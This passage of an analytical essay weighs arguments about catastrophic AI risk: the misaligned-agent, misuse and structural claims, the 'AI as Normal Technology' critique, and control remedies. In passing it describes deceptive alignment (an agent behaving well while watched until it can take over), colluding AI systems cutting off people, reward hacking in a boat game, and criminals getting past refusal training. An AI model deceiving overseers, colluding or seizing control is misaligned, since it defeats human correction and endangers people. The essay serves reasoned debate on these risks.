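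The answer is persuasive for a chatbot that insults its customers, because the company loses money straight away. It is weaker for an agent that behaves well until it can take over, because companies have no complaints to respond to until it is too late. Nielsen gives the same explanation for why markets neglected the dangers of asbestos. If deceptive alignment is possible, then at least some alignment research belongs among the kinds of safety he wants more of.

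A further objection is that AI might take over without inventing anything. The commenter who raised it imagines ordinary robots and AI systems running more and more of the world's infrastructure, until they all collude and cut people off from what they need to live. The commenter guessed that Nielsen would call the AI itself the ruinous technology, but found this a stretch, since the hypothesis is normally about something that a person with few resources could deploy. Nielsen partly agrees in his postscript. He writes that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, and would fit his version of the hypothesis only if it later became cheap. It could fit Bostrom's version from the start, since that allows for expensive technologies.

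That fixes the definition but not the main difficulty. If the same robots had stayed loyal, the power cuts would not have happened, so here it matters a great deal who directs the machines. Nielsen could reply that loyal robots would give their owner the same ability to cut everyone off. That is true, but people can bargain with an owner, vote against him or wait for him to die, and he will probably want some other people around. Another commenter was about right to say that whether people can control ASI isn't fundamental to whether it is dangerous, but is fundamental to what they should do about it.

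Finally, merging the categories makes it harder to notice when someone switches between them. Byrnes complained that newcomers who hear about existential risk tend to assume somebody wanted the AI to kill people, even after he has insisted 25 times that he means the opposite. Without separate words for the two cases, such a listener may agree with him about terrorists while he believes they have agreed about rogue agents. Krueger would like speakers to say exactly what they are talking about instead of relying on these labels. But he also wrote that, even for people who think pure accidents are more likely, the structural story is "more plausible to more people and a sufficient cause for concern". Choosing the argument that more people will accept is ordinary persuasion, and it is honest if the conclusion needs only that argument, but a critic would also expect it from someone defending a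 motte.

Surveys can have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" as one of its risks. The definition covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so the category reflects Nielsen's view. One expert quoted in the study named AI-enabled cyberweapons and the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats among their top concerns. Someone thinking only of these threats could rate the category very highly, and an advocate could then cite the rating to support a warning about rogue agents.

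Mixed cases can be described without losing track of their parts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts each risk by several features, including whether anyone intended the harm and how many agents took part. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and leaves open what kind of entity causes it. A scheme like this can record that a terrorist gave the first order and that the AI agent later exceeded it. Ngo's coalition could have its own entry, and a critic could still see which entry an advocate was defending.

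### What the reply concedes

Nielsen's view, applied consistently, escapes the charge. He states the claim about power first, rests his case on it and treats loss of control as one way things could go wrong. His proposals also fit that claim. He wants new ideas for governing technology, stronger defences outside the AI companies, and perhaps a pause or a slowdown, which would all make sense even if every AI system were obedient. The invented law would be of little use to him, since an agent proven to have no hidden aims could still discover something terrible while working for the people in the laboratory. He might still want to stop them from running the agent, but he would then have to explain how the discovery would get past the vetted staff.

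Nielsen, who holds this view, agrees with the critics about a good deal. He says outright that making rogue ASI the most discussed danger was a mistake that misled both sceptics and advocates. He is conceding a point about emphasis and strategy, and still thinks that machines might go rogue. But someone who spent years calling misaligned agents the main danger can't adopt his view and also say that nothing has changed. They would have to admit that they had emphasised the wrong thing, or show that they had been talking about power all along, as a few of the field's founders perhaps could.

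People can support the same policy for different reasons. One commenter thought Nielsen's position in the essay resembled that of MIRI, which has given up on alignment in favour of stopping the rush towards advanced AI. Both could sign a petition for a pause. One could find out which claim signatories rely on by asking if they would lift the pause once alignment was proved to be solved. Nielsen would presumably say no, because armies and cults would soon have obedient machines of their own. Someone who would say yes is relying on the misaligned-agent claim, and has to defend it against people who think the machines would obey anyway.

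## Critics who accept misuse and structural harm but doubt rogue agents

Some people who doubt the misaligned-agent claim accept the more modest ones. They expect, and say unprompted, that criminals will use AI and that companies and governments will do damage with it. Bringing up terrorists does not address their doubts, because they already accept that risk. Nielsen complained that people who find rogue machines implausible go on to dismiss all existential risk from AI, but these critics have thought about the other dangers at some length.

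The best-known critics in this group are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, not that AI is minor. They present this as a worldview and as the median outcome they expect, without assigning probabilities.

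### Why people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute the inference from capability to power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They favor limiting the power of AI systems. On their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

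These critics expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make people cautious, and a system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The critics also imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

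That filter would catch a machine that takes orders too literally, but not Cotra's Alex, which behaves well whenever people are checking. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it, and they can also examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help. If all that fails, the deceptive system still has to get past the same outside defences that would stop a criminal.

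These critics think people can control AI systems without approving every action. They expect case-by-case approval to fail, because the person will approve actions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor will win. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set limit, reversible actions, and "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its job requires. A simpler, more reliable AI system could also monitor a more capable one. Shah and colleagues, who take rogue agents seriously, plan to use some of the same methods, so the disagreement is mostly about whether these methods will be enough.

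Narayanan and Kapoor distrust one design, a system trained by reinforcement to maximise a single score over a long period. They expected such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real situations. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They found many problems with Google's account, which didn't define what counted as human help and came without the code. But they thought the project added to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Students often build simple operating systems, and public examples are easy to find, so the task was hardly open-ended. Still, the claim that agents are ineffective is becoming a weaker reason not to worry about them.

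### Accidents, misuse and wider harm

Narayanan and Kapoor count accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment among the risks that could be catastrophic or even existential. So they accept the misuse claim and the part of the structural claim that concerns arms races.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect many careless companies to do badly in the market, and regulation to fill the gaps. Of the four self-driving car companies they compare, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and has done well. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose self-driving car killed a person in 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these different outcomes. Four companies are a small sample, though, and a crash is fairly easy to trace to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where research on the harms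 remains inconclusive, companies pushed one another towards more aggressive recommendation feeds, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media more than cars.

They see less reason for countries to compete in ways that lead to accidents, because a country that neglects safety mostly hurts itself. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. However, they leave out military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the missile submarines that Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about.

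On misuse, these critics argue that an AI model usually lacks information about how its output will be used. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal a password, and the request looks the same either way. Training the model to refuse will therefore either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. They would rely mainly on later defences, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the point where someone tries to obtain the materials. This approach works best when an attack has to pass through a place that defenders can watch, which is true of phishing and may be true of biological attacks.

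Narayanan and Kapoor also list harms they consider large but not catastrophic, including inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press. They think these harms matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. Kulveit and colleagues would object that such harms could compound until people lost all their influence. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, since they expect people to move to new work as machines make the old work cheap, which would preserve some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. But they give no argument for their claim that systemic harms are unlikely to be existential, and anyone who doubts their prediction about work has little reason to accept it.

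### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build it or banning the release of open models. People often defend these policies by citing biological weapons and cyberattacks, as the advocate did at the invented public meeting. Like the critic at that meeting, Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point about terrorists, but unlike the critic, they go on to deny that restricting AI is the right response.

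These critics oppose restricting who can build capable AI models, largely for practical reasons. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If only a few companies could supply AI, a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it, as worms once spread through the many computers running Windows. And a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared when somebody leaked or stole a model. These critics want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm, through early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks and better defences for likely targets.

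Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they also favour promoting competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Their opponents prefer to concentrate AI in a few hands, which might contain a superintelligence but worsen the harms of concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise can remove this conflict.

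They make a related complaint about California's 2024 AI safety bill. In their experience, many of its opponents felt the state was exceeding its authority, because the justifications offered didn't convince people who rejected the bill's "unstated premises". This is close to the motte-and-bailey charge, but they object to a missing argument and don't accuse anyone of retreating from one.

They returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government process. The invented law about the sealed laboratory does the first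 two, so by their standard it would need an unusually good justification.

They also doubt that AI can be controlled the way nuclear weapons are. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some extent because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that rivals can match the leading systems within months. They fear that governments would respond by taking increasing control over what people may publish. In an earlier case, the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. The comparison is a good warning about overreach, but the danger from encryption was mostly that it helped criminals hide, while the fears about AI include that it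 could help them make a plague.

### The published replies

Scott Alexander, who brought the motte-and-bailey idea to a wide audience, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project's members also wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon. Two of the six claims he disputes directly concern rogue agents: that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it, and that they can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority.

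Narayanan and Kapoor didn't answer Alexander point by point, because they thought he had mostly talked past them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they were if anything more confident, writing that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also don't share Alexander's view that it is crucial whether AI can improve itself, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

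The two sides also disagree about what to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never pushed our ancestors to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from our tools, including AI, and that AI should be compared with people who use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this makes the claim true by construction, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. It notes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov still argued in 2017 that a person and a computer together beat the strongest computer alone, although the human had stopped adding anything sometime around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute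 the chess result to speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the counterexample of predicting the shapes of proteins, where human accuracy had levelled off at about 40% and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

People with AI to help them can match a rogue system only if their own AI is on their side. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on there being some systems that people can trust, even if the most capable ones aren't among them.

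Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurement settled whether it would. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead compares misalignment to nuclear war, where closer observation can't settle how history will turn out. Neither comparison establishes how large the risk is. If AI does resemble the asteroid, more research is worthwhile, as Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but the resemblance is a poor reason to relax before the results are in.

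The same author concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right about slow adoption, and even that their policy conclusions may be correct, though for other reasons. The author also names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. If that means people using AI to make pathogens, Narayanan and Kapoor already accept the danger, so it can't count against their doubts about rogue agents.

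Somebody could turn the motte-and-bailey charge on Narayanan and Kapoor. In the guide, they reduce their thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm once people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim", and it is much easier to defend than their bolder claim that advanced AI won't be hard to control. Their title makes the charge easier to bring. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to take over much of what people do within a few decades. A friendly review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, predicts that the label will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". But Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the bolder claim separately, and they tell readers that someone can coherently accept their economic argument without their safety argument. The charge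 would fit a follower who cited slow adoption as proof that rogue agents are impossible.

### A review of 81 papers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly from the history of technology. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil instead reviewed academic articles about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 articles and kept 81 after removing duplicates, checking abstracts and reading the remaining articles more closely. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

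Bareis and colleagues were not impressed by the papers they reviewed. Many treated AI as a competitor to humans and measured its progress by games and tests. A considerable proportion linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. Leonard Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that language agents could bring the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI down to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make a guess look like a measurement. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, electricity, investment and politics. In one exception, David Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth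 in intelligence unlikely.

This is a fair criticism of many academic papers, but it doesn't much weaken the misaligned-agent claim. Grace's three premises don't mention consciousness, and an agent could take control of a company's computers without feeling anything. The review uses words like "many" and seldom gives counts, so it is hard to tell how common each fault was. The databases also leave out the books, blogs and forum posts where people developed most of the argument. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals because they expected rigorous reviewing there, but acknowledge that this excludes some of the field's views, especially critical ones.

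These critics want people to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the conditions in which companies build and use AI. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, and that a dramatic story about extinction draws it away from the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They also suspect that companies benefit from the story because it makes their products sound immensely powerful. Their other argument applies even to people who care only about catastrophe. Any future AI system will need data centres, money and permission from somebody, so a forecast that ignores these things is missing some of its premises. This demand is sensible, but a forecaster could meet it and still conclude that the data centres will be built and that rogue agents will run in them.

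Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think research might settle the question. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments should fund that research, which would mean giving rogue agents more attention for a while.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, the Munk Debates held a debate in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The motion is a stronger version of the umbrella claim. It leaves open how the threat would arise, but the threat must be worse than an ordinary catastrophe, so someone could expect terrorists to kill a great many people with AI and still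 oppose the motion.

Bengio and Tegmark both argued that machines might soon surpass people and pursue goals of their own, and that people might deliberately give such machines destructive goals. Tegmark added that machines might simply outcompete people.

LeCun mostly responded to the claim about misaligned agents. He said that existing systems were far less intelligent than people feared, and that engineers would build later ones with objectives and guardrails that kept them safe, and would improve them gradually, as they had aircraft engines. This argument doesn't address people who leave out the guardrails on purpose. For that case he argued separately that the good side would have better AI than the bad side. Mitchell agreed that AI did harm but thought the existential scenarios were speculative and distracted from the harm it was already doing. That is an argument about priorities,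 and Bengio and Tegmark could have accepted some of it without conceding the motion.

The two sides also understood "threat" differently. Tegmark took the motion literally, so that any real chance of extinction was enough, and neither LeCun nor Mitchell claimed that the chance was zero. That reading left little to debate, but it would also count a large enough asteroid as an existential threat even if its chance of hitting us were tiny. LeCun and Mitchell were asking whether the danger was likely enough to deserve special attention. Bengio came closest to identifying a real disagreement when he said that he would side with Mitchell if he thought human-level AI was many decades or centuries away, since she could then have argued about when it would arrive.

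Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed it, won because the series awards victory to the side that gains votes. The vote didn't record which claim people had in mind. Some of those who changed sides may have stopped believing in rogue machines, and others may have decided that terrorists could never kill everybody.

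### What these critics must defend

Doubting that AI agents will go rogue is no reason to think that people could do only limited harm with obedient ones. A critic who thinks misuse will stay below catastrophe needs an argument about attackers and defenders, and one who thinks the same of structural harm needs an argument about AI races, war and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this for misuse. In their 2026 essay, they say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the slow adoption that reassures them about jobs offers little protection from criminals.

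These critics have also granted the umbrella claim by accepting that misuse could be catastrophic. They might try to retract this by saying, as they did in 2025, that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. That would work if AI added nothing to the danger, but they accept that it may lower some barriers to information. They therefore couldn't consistently tell a voter that AI poses no catastrophic risk, and they disagree with the advocates about which dangers are largest and what to do about them.

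Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, resilience, also needs defending. It protects people only if somebody builds it, and they describe the American government's efforts so far as underwhelming. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. An advocate of restrictions could agree with nearly everything they say about resilience and ask for limits on access until it exists. Their best reply is that the limits would gain only a few months, which depends on how fast other developers catch up.

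These critics can't set rogue agents aside completely either. Anyone who favours releasing open models, knowing that this would make a superintelligent system harder to control, is betting that such a system is unlikely or that people could contain it. The bet may be a good one, but declining to put a probability on the danger doesn't reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that agents have since attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other targets.

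## Whether support for one claim carries over to another

Someone who accepts the misuse claim but doubts that agents will go rogue might wonder whether accepting the first claim should reduce her doubt. A system that can help a terrorist make a pathogen must be very capable, and the misaligned-agent claim is about very capable systems. An advocate could tell her that she is already halfway to accepting that claim too. The last of the four tests for the motte-and-bailey charge is whether people credit the bold claim with support that belongs to a modest one, and the result depends on whether the advocate is right.

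Some simple sums help to answer this. All the percentages in them are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Three separate risks

Suppose the misaligned-agent claim has a probability of 10%, and the misuse and structural claims have 5% each. Suppose also that the three are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The umbrella claim is false only if all three are false, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.2%. The umbrella claim therefore has a probability of about 18.8%.

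If a critic now persuades everyone that the misaligned-agent claim, the boldest of the claims, deserves a probability of only 2%, it has lost four fifths of its earlier probability. The same calculation then puts the umbrella claim at 11.6%. An advocate who quotes only that figure can still truthfully say that AI has more than a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe.

But a measure that helps only against misaligned agents has lost most of its value, because it used to address 10 percentage points of risk and now addresses 2. (It would lower the umbrella figure by slightly less, about 9 points before and 1.8 now, because people or institutions would sometimes have caused a catastrophe anyway.) If the measure is worth taking only when it removes at least 5 points of risk, the critic is right to reject it, even though both sides still agree that AI is dangerous.

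The three claims probably aren't independent. The original umbrella figure would be 10% if the two smaller dangers arose only when agents also went rogue, and 20% if no two of the dangers could arise together. Either way, the critic has lowered the estimated risk of agents going rogue from 10% to 2%.

### Why agreement doesn't always travel

Philosophers say that one claim *probabilistically supports* another if learning the first makes the second more likely. In *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, Roche uses a card drawn at random from an ordinary pack to show that this kind of support can fail to pass along a chain. Learning that the card is a heart makes it certain that the card is red, and learning only that it is red raises the chance that it is a diamond from a quarter to a half. But learning that the card is a heart rules out its being a diamond.

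The umbrella claim can play the part of "red". Learning only that the umbrella claim is true should raise your probability for the misaligned-agent claim from 10% to about 53%, because rogue agents account for 10 of the original 18.8 percentage points. Learning that terrorists will use AI to cause a catastrophe also makes the umbrella claim certain, but it leaves the misaligned-agent claim at 10%, because the claims are independent and the terrorists fully explain why the umbrella claim is true. It would therefore be a mistake to reason from the terrorists to the umbrella claim, and from there to the conclusion that rogue agents are more likely than not.

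Few people would make this mistake with the numbers in front of them, but it is easier to make in conversation. A listener who hears that many experts consider AI a catastrophic risk can reasonably become more worried about rogue agents. If he then learns that the experts were all thinking of terrorists using AI, he should drop most of that added worry.

### When it does

Roche credits Tomoji Shogenji with a condition that guarantees support will pass along the chain. The middle claim has to "screen off" the first from the last, which means that once you know whether the middle claim is true, learning the first gives you no further evidence about the last. For example, if a reliable friend sees the card and tells you it is red, you should think a heart more likely. Her report is evidence about the suit only because it is evidence about the colour.

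The claim that very capable AI will exist can work in the same way, because all three narrower claims assume it. Suppose people think there is a 40% chance that such AI will exist, and a 10% chance that it will cause an agent catastrophe if it does. The misaligned-agent claim then has a probability of 4%. Now suppose they learn that an AI system gave criminals expert help with a difficult laboratory task, conclude that AI is advancing faster than they thought, and raise the 40% to 60%. If the 10% stays the same, the probability of the misaligned-agent claim rises to 6%.

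Support for the misuse claim can carry over to the misaligned-agent claim, and an advocate is entitled to say so. But it doesn't change the 10% figure, which critics dispute. Even certainty that very capable AI was coming would raise the probability of the misaligned-agent claim only to 10%. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor already expect AI to keep getting more capable, so news that it is doing so should hardly change their views.

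The same evidence may also directly raise or lower the 10%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without some alignment, because people can't carry out long plans with a system that doesn't reliably follow them. If an AI system faithfully works through a criminal's plan for several weeks, that is some evidence that such systems do what their users ask. If this evidence lowers the 10% to 6%, the probability of the misaligned-agent claim becomes 3.6% (60% × 6%), slightly below the original 4%. As with the heart and the diamond, the evidence supports the middle claim without supporting the last one.

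Now suppose that the developers had trained the system to refuse such requests and the criminal got round the training. Such training is easy to undo, as Nielsen also pointed out, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this makes it look like "a shallow behavioral gloss". That is some evidence that developers can't reliably give a system the aims they want it to have. If it raises the 10% to 12%, the probability of the misaligned-agent claim rises to 7.2%. This case meets Roche's own, weaker condition, which lets the first claim sometimes favour the last for additional reasons, as long as the first never counts against the last once you know whether the middle claim is true.

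An advocate who cites a case of misuse as evidence of the risk from rogue agents should say what the system was supposed to do, because "AI helped a criminal" could describe a system that worked exactly as designed or one that deviated from its developers' instructions.

Evidence about competition carries over more easily, because a company that skips safety tests to keep up with its rivals is also more likely to release a misaligned agent if training produces one. But a critic who thinks training won't produce such agents can accept this without becoming much more worried about them.

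### Which claim each remedy needs

Shah and colleagues sort risks by the precautions each one requires. One can also start from a precaution and ask which claim would have to be true to make it worthwhile.

| Remedy | Claim it needs | What it leaves alone or may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Misaligned-agent | May make AI more useful to malicious people |
| Limits on access and open weights | Misuse, by outsiders | Leaves more power with the few who keep access |
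| Security against insiders | Misuse, by thieves and disloyal staff; partly misaligned-agent | Doesn't stop people whom the owner has authorised |
| Rules on concentrated power | Misuse, by people in charge; structural | Does little about an agent that nobody controls |
| A halt to development | Any of the three, if the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet | Leaves the dangers of existing systems |

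A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the *International AI Safety Report* found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when developers publish the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that publishing them makes it harder to ensure that people deploy the model in an aligned way, so the misaligned-agent claim could also lend some support to limits on open weights. But published weights also help independent researchers study alignment.

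Security against insiders is also relevant to both the claim that people might steal a model's weights and the claim that the model might go rogue. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access the weights unilaterally, by having staff work through interfaces the company can protect. They also plan to treat the model as an untrusted insider. Someone who worries only about thieves and someone who worries only about rogue agents could therefore agree on part of the security budget.

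Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the risk of AI systems having unpredictable or misaligned goals from the risks of misuse by small actors and by large ones in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic has written a "constitution" to guide its model Claude. Fortune (2026) thought it telling how often Amodei mentions this document as a protection against risks from bioterrorism to a model's escape from human control, since it also sets Anthropic's products apart from its competitors'. The constitution could well reduce both of these risks, but each benefit needs its own evidence. A test in which Claude refuses to discuss pathogens shows very little about what a model would do if it had the goal of escaping.

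Some remedies don't require choosing between the claims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call social measures "uniform improvements" if they reduce the risk of either takeover or misuse without increasing the other. Their candidates include outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, checks on who a company's customers are, and slowing or stopping particularly dangerous kinds of development. Much of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would probably qualify too. An advocate of these measures can move between the claims without gaining an unfair advantage, provided the measures help with both.

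### Two kinds of misuse

The table separates misuse by outsiders from misuse by people in charge because the same precautions don't work against both. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the forum comment mentioned earlier, which criticises people who work on misuse. Misuse by outsiders involves weak groups that gain the means to do enormous harm from AI, while misuse by people in charge involves already powerful people who gain far more power over everybody else. For example, a head of government might use AI to install a permanent dictatorship, or the chief executive of an AI company might use it to try to rule the world.

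Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, helps stop terrorists from misusing it. It does much less to stop misuse by the people in charge, who may be able to use a version without those safeguards. Shlegeris calls the argument for this work a motte-and-bailey. The motte is that somebody has to stop terrorists from using AI to cause mass harm. The bailey is that this work will deal with the main dangers of misuse, so the people doing it aren't causing huge risks themselves.

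Suppose the 5% for misuse is made up of 2 percentage points from outsiders and 3 from people in charge. A new method of training models to refuse stops half of the outsiders, which removes 1 point. If the company announces that it has halved the risk of misuse, listeners will think it has removed 2.5 points, even though the company has talked only about misuse and hasn't mentioned rogue agents.

Shlegeris thinks this confusion leads people to focus too much on technical defences against the less worrying danger and too little on the more worrying one. He quotes another forum user, who says theft of the models isn't the main danger because the people in charge will be "fully authorized to misuse them". Security against insiders might catch a disloyal engineer, but it wouldn't stop an owner who orders the misuse. Shlegeris suggests transparency instead, because a tiny group will find it harder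 to seize power if more people know what is going on.

One commenter defended technical measures. If a chief executive planned a coup using a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the model would probably refuse the worst ones. The executive would then need a version that never refuses, and the company could have a process for restricting access to it. This is a good reason to think that some protection against outsiders also works against people in charge. But the same commenter accepted that it would not help against the ordinary ways powerful people gain more power, such as closer surveillance of dissidents. Another commenter added that governments may take control of advanced AI, and that stopping them from misusing it is probably a political problem.

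Shlegeris says many discussions of misuse make this mistake but doesn't name any, so his comment is better evidence that the mistake is possible than that it is common. At least one prominent essay avoids it. Amodei discusses large and small actors separately, and proposes export controls on hardware and legal limits on surveillance for the large ones.

### Saying what an argument covers

A short statement of scope can prevent such confusion, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) show in *Artificial Intelligence*. They review two arguments for catastrophic risk, one about AI systems that seek power and the other about AI that improves very rapidly once it can contribute to AI research. In the introduction they say they will focus on risk "intrinsic to certain kinds of AI systems", and not on human error or malicious misuse. They add that they aren't calling the other risks smaller,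 and they cite research on those risks in a footnote.

They keep to this when they discuss objections. One objection is that companies will design safe systems because a catastrophe would be bad for business. The advocate at the invented public meeting might have answered that terrorists don't care about business, but Bales and colleagues answer that well-meaning developers may fail to foresee what their systems will do. For example, developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it steered in circles to collect more points instead of trying to win. This falls far short of a machine seizing power, but it does address the objection.

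Their argument does draw on the other dangers in places. They say that competition between companies and between governments might lead people to deploy dangerous systems. That is a structural point, but they use it to support a step in the argument about agents. In another footnote they mention, as a separate route to the same danger, that people might deliberately give AI power-seeking goals. This route wouldn't depend on the usual argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power.

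Bales and colleagues conclude that it is still unsettled whether AI systems are likely to seek power. They make clear which claim they are defending and how far they have got. Adam Bales also wrote the paper about a polycrisis, where he assumes that nobody builds an insatiable agent. Someone who rejects the premises of one paper can still accept the other.

### Remedies that work against each other

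People who accept more than one of the claims have a further problem, because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western AGI development into a single project. One project might be easier to guard than several, which would keep dangerous systems from terrorists and rival states. It would also end the race between Western companies.

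But the people in charge of that project would have much more power than anyone running one company among several. They would have no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell their best systems to the rest of the world. Someone could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to a small group. The project would also work more closely with the American government, so there would be fewer independent centres of power. Forethought considers safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbidding the project to pay for political lobbying. However, a single project could drop a safeguard once it was powerful enough, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

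Suppose that merging the projects would cut the risk of misuse by outsiders such as terrorists from 2 points to 1, but raise the risk of misuse by people in charge from 3 points to 5. An advocate who mentioned only terrorists could honestly report that the merger had halved the danger, even though the total risk of misuse would have risen from 5 points to 6.

Forethought finds it very unclear whether merging the projects would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The effect on the risk from rogue agents is also uncertain, because Western companies would race each other less but China might speed up in response. One reader objected that the conclusion depends on a low chance of AI takeover, since who controls the project matters only if the AI remains under human control. The objection is fair, because two people could agree completely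 about terrorists and dictators but disagree about the merger if one gives the misaligned-agent claim a 10% probability and the other gives it 2%.

Alignment research can cause a similar conflict, apart from Nielsen's complaint that it brings dangerous AI sooner. Many safety researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it after building it if its aims turn out to be wrong. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who gains control of a corrigible system can also redirect it towards something terrible. A system that resisted misuse would reduce this risk, but it might also resist its developers if they tried to correct a mistake they had made.

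They see more promise in research on *robustness*, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile requests. This research could protect a system from outsiders, and they see no equally direct way for it to cause a misuse catastrophe. But they acknowledge that a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct.

### When several reasons make one case

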